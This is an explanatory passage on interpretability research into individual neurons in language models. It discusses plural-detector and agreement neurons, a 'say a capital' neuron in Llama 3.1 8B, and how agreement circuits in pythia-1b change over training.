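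Yao and colleagues use the name "plural detectors" for the ten neurons at the subject because their activations are high on plural subjects and about the same on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. Ablation alone could not have shown that these neurons detect plurals, because a neuron that detected singular subjects could also be necessary for agreement.

Some of the eight later neurons seem to oppose the correct verb. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT, where a set of neurons strongly favoured the grammatical form and many others weakly opposed it. The paper suggests that the weak ones may specialise in something else, such as words that often occur together. If so, removing one might improve agreement, but the label "anti-agreement neuron" would describe a side effect of its role.

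Descriptions of what activates a neuron and what it does can also differ. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. One neuron in layer 23 was automatically described as activating on the word "is" in text about state capitals. In most of their 50 questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The researchers put the neuron in a group they named "say a capital", which describes its effect better than the word that activates it does.

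Even a well-supported role may apply only to one version of a model. In pythia-1b, subject-verb agreement was already 99.0% accurate early in training and was 94.8% accurate at the end. In between, the attention heads that mainly carried the subject's number changed from two in layer 15 to one in layer 13, and many of the neurons involved changed which head they worked with. An ablation early in training would therefore have given a different account of how the model made verbs agree than one at the end.
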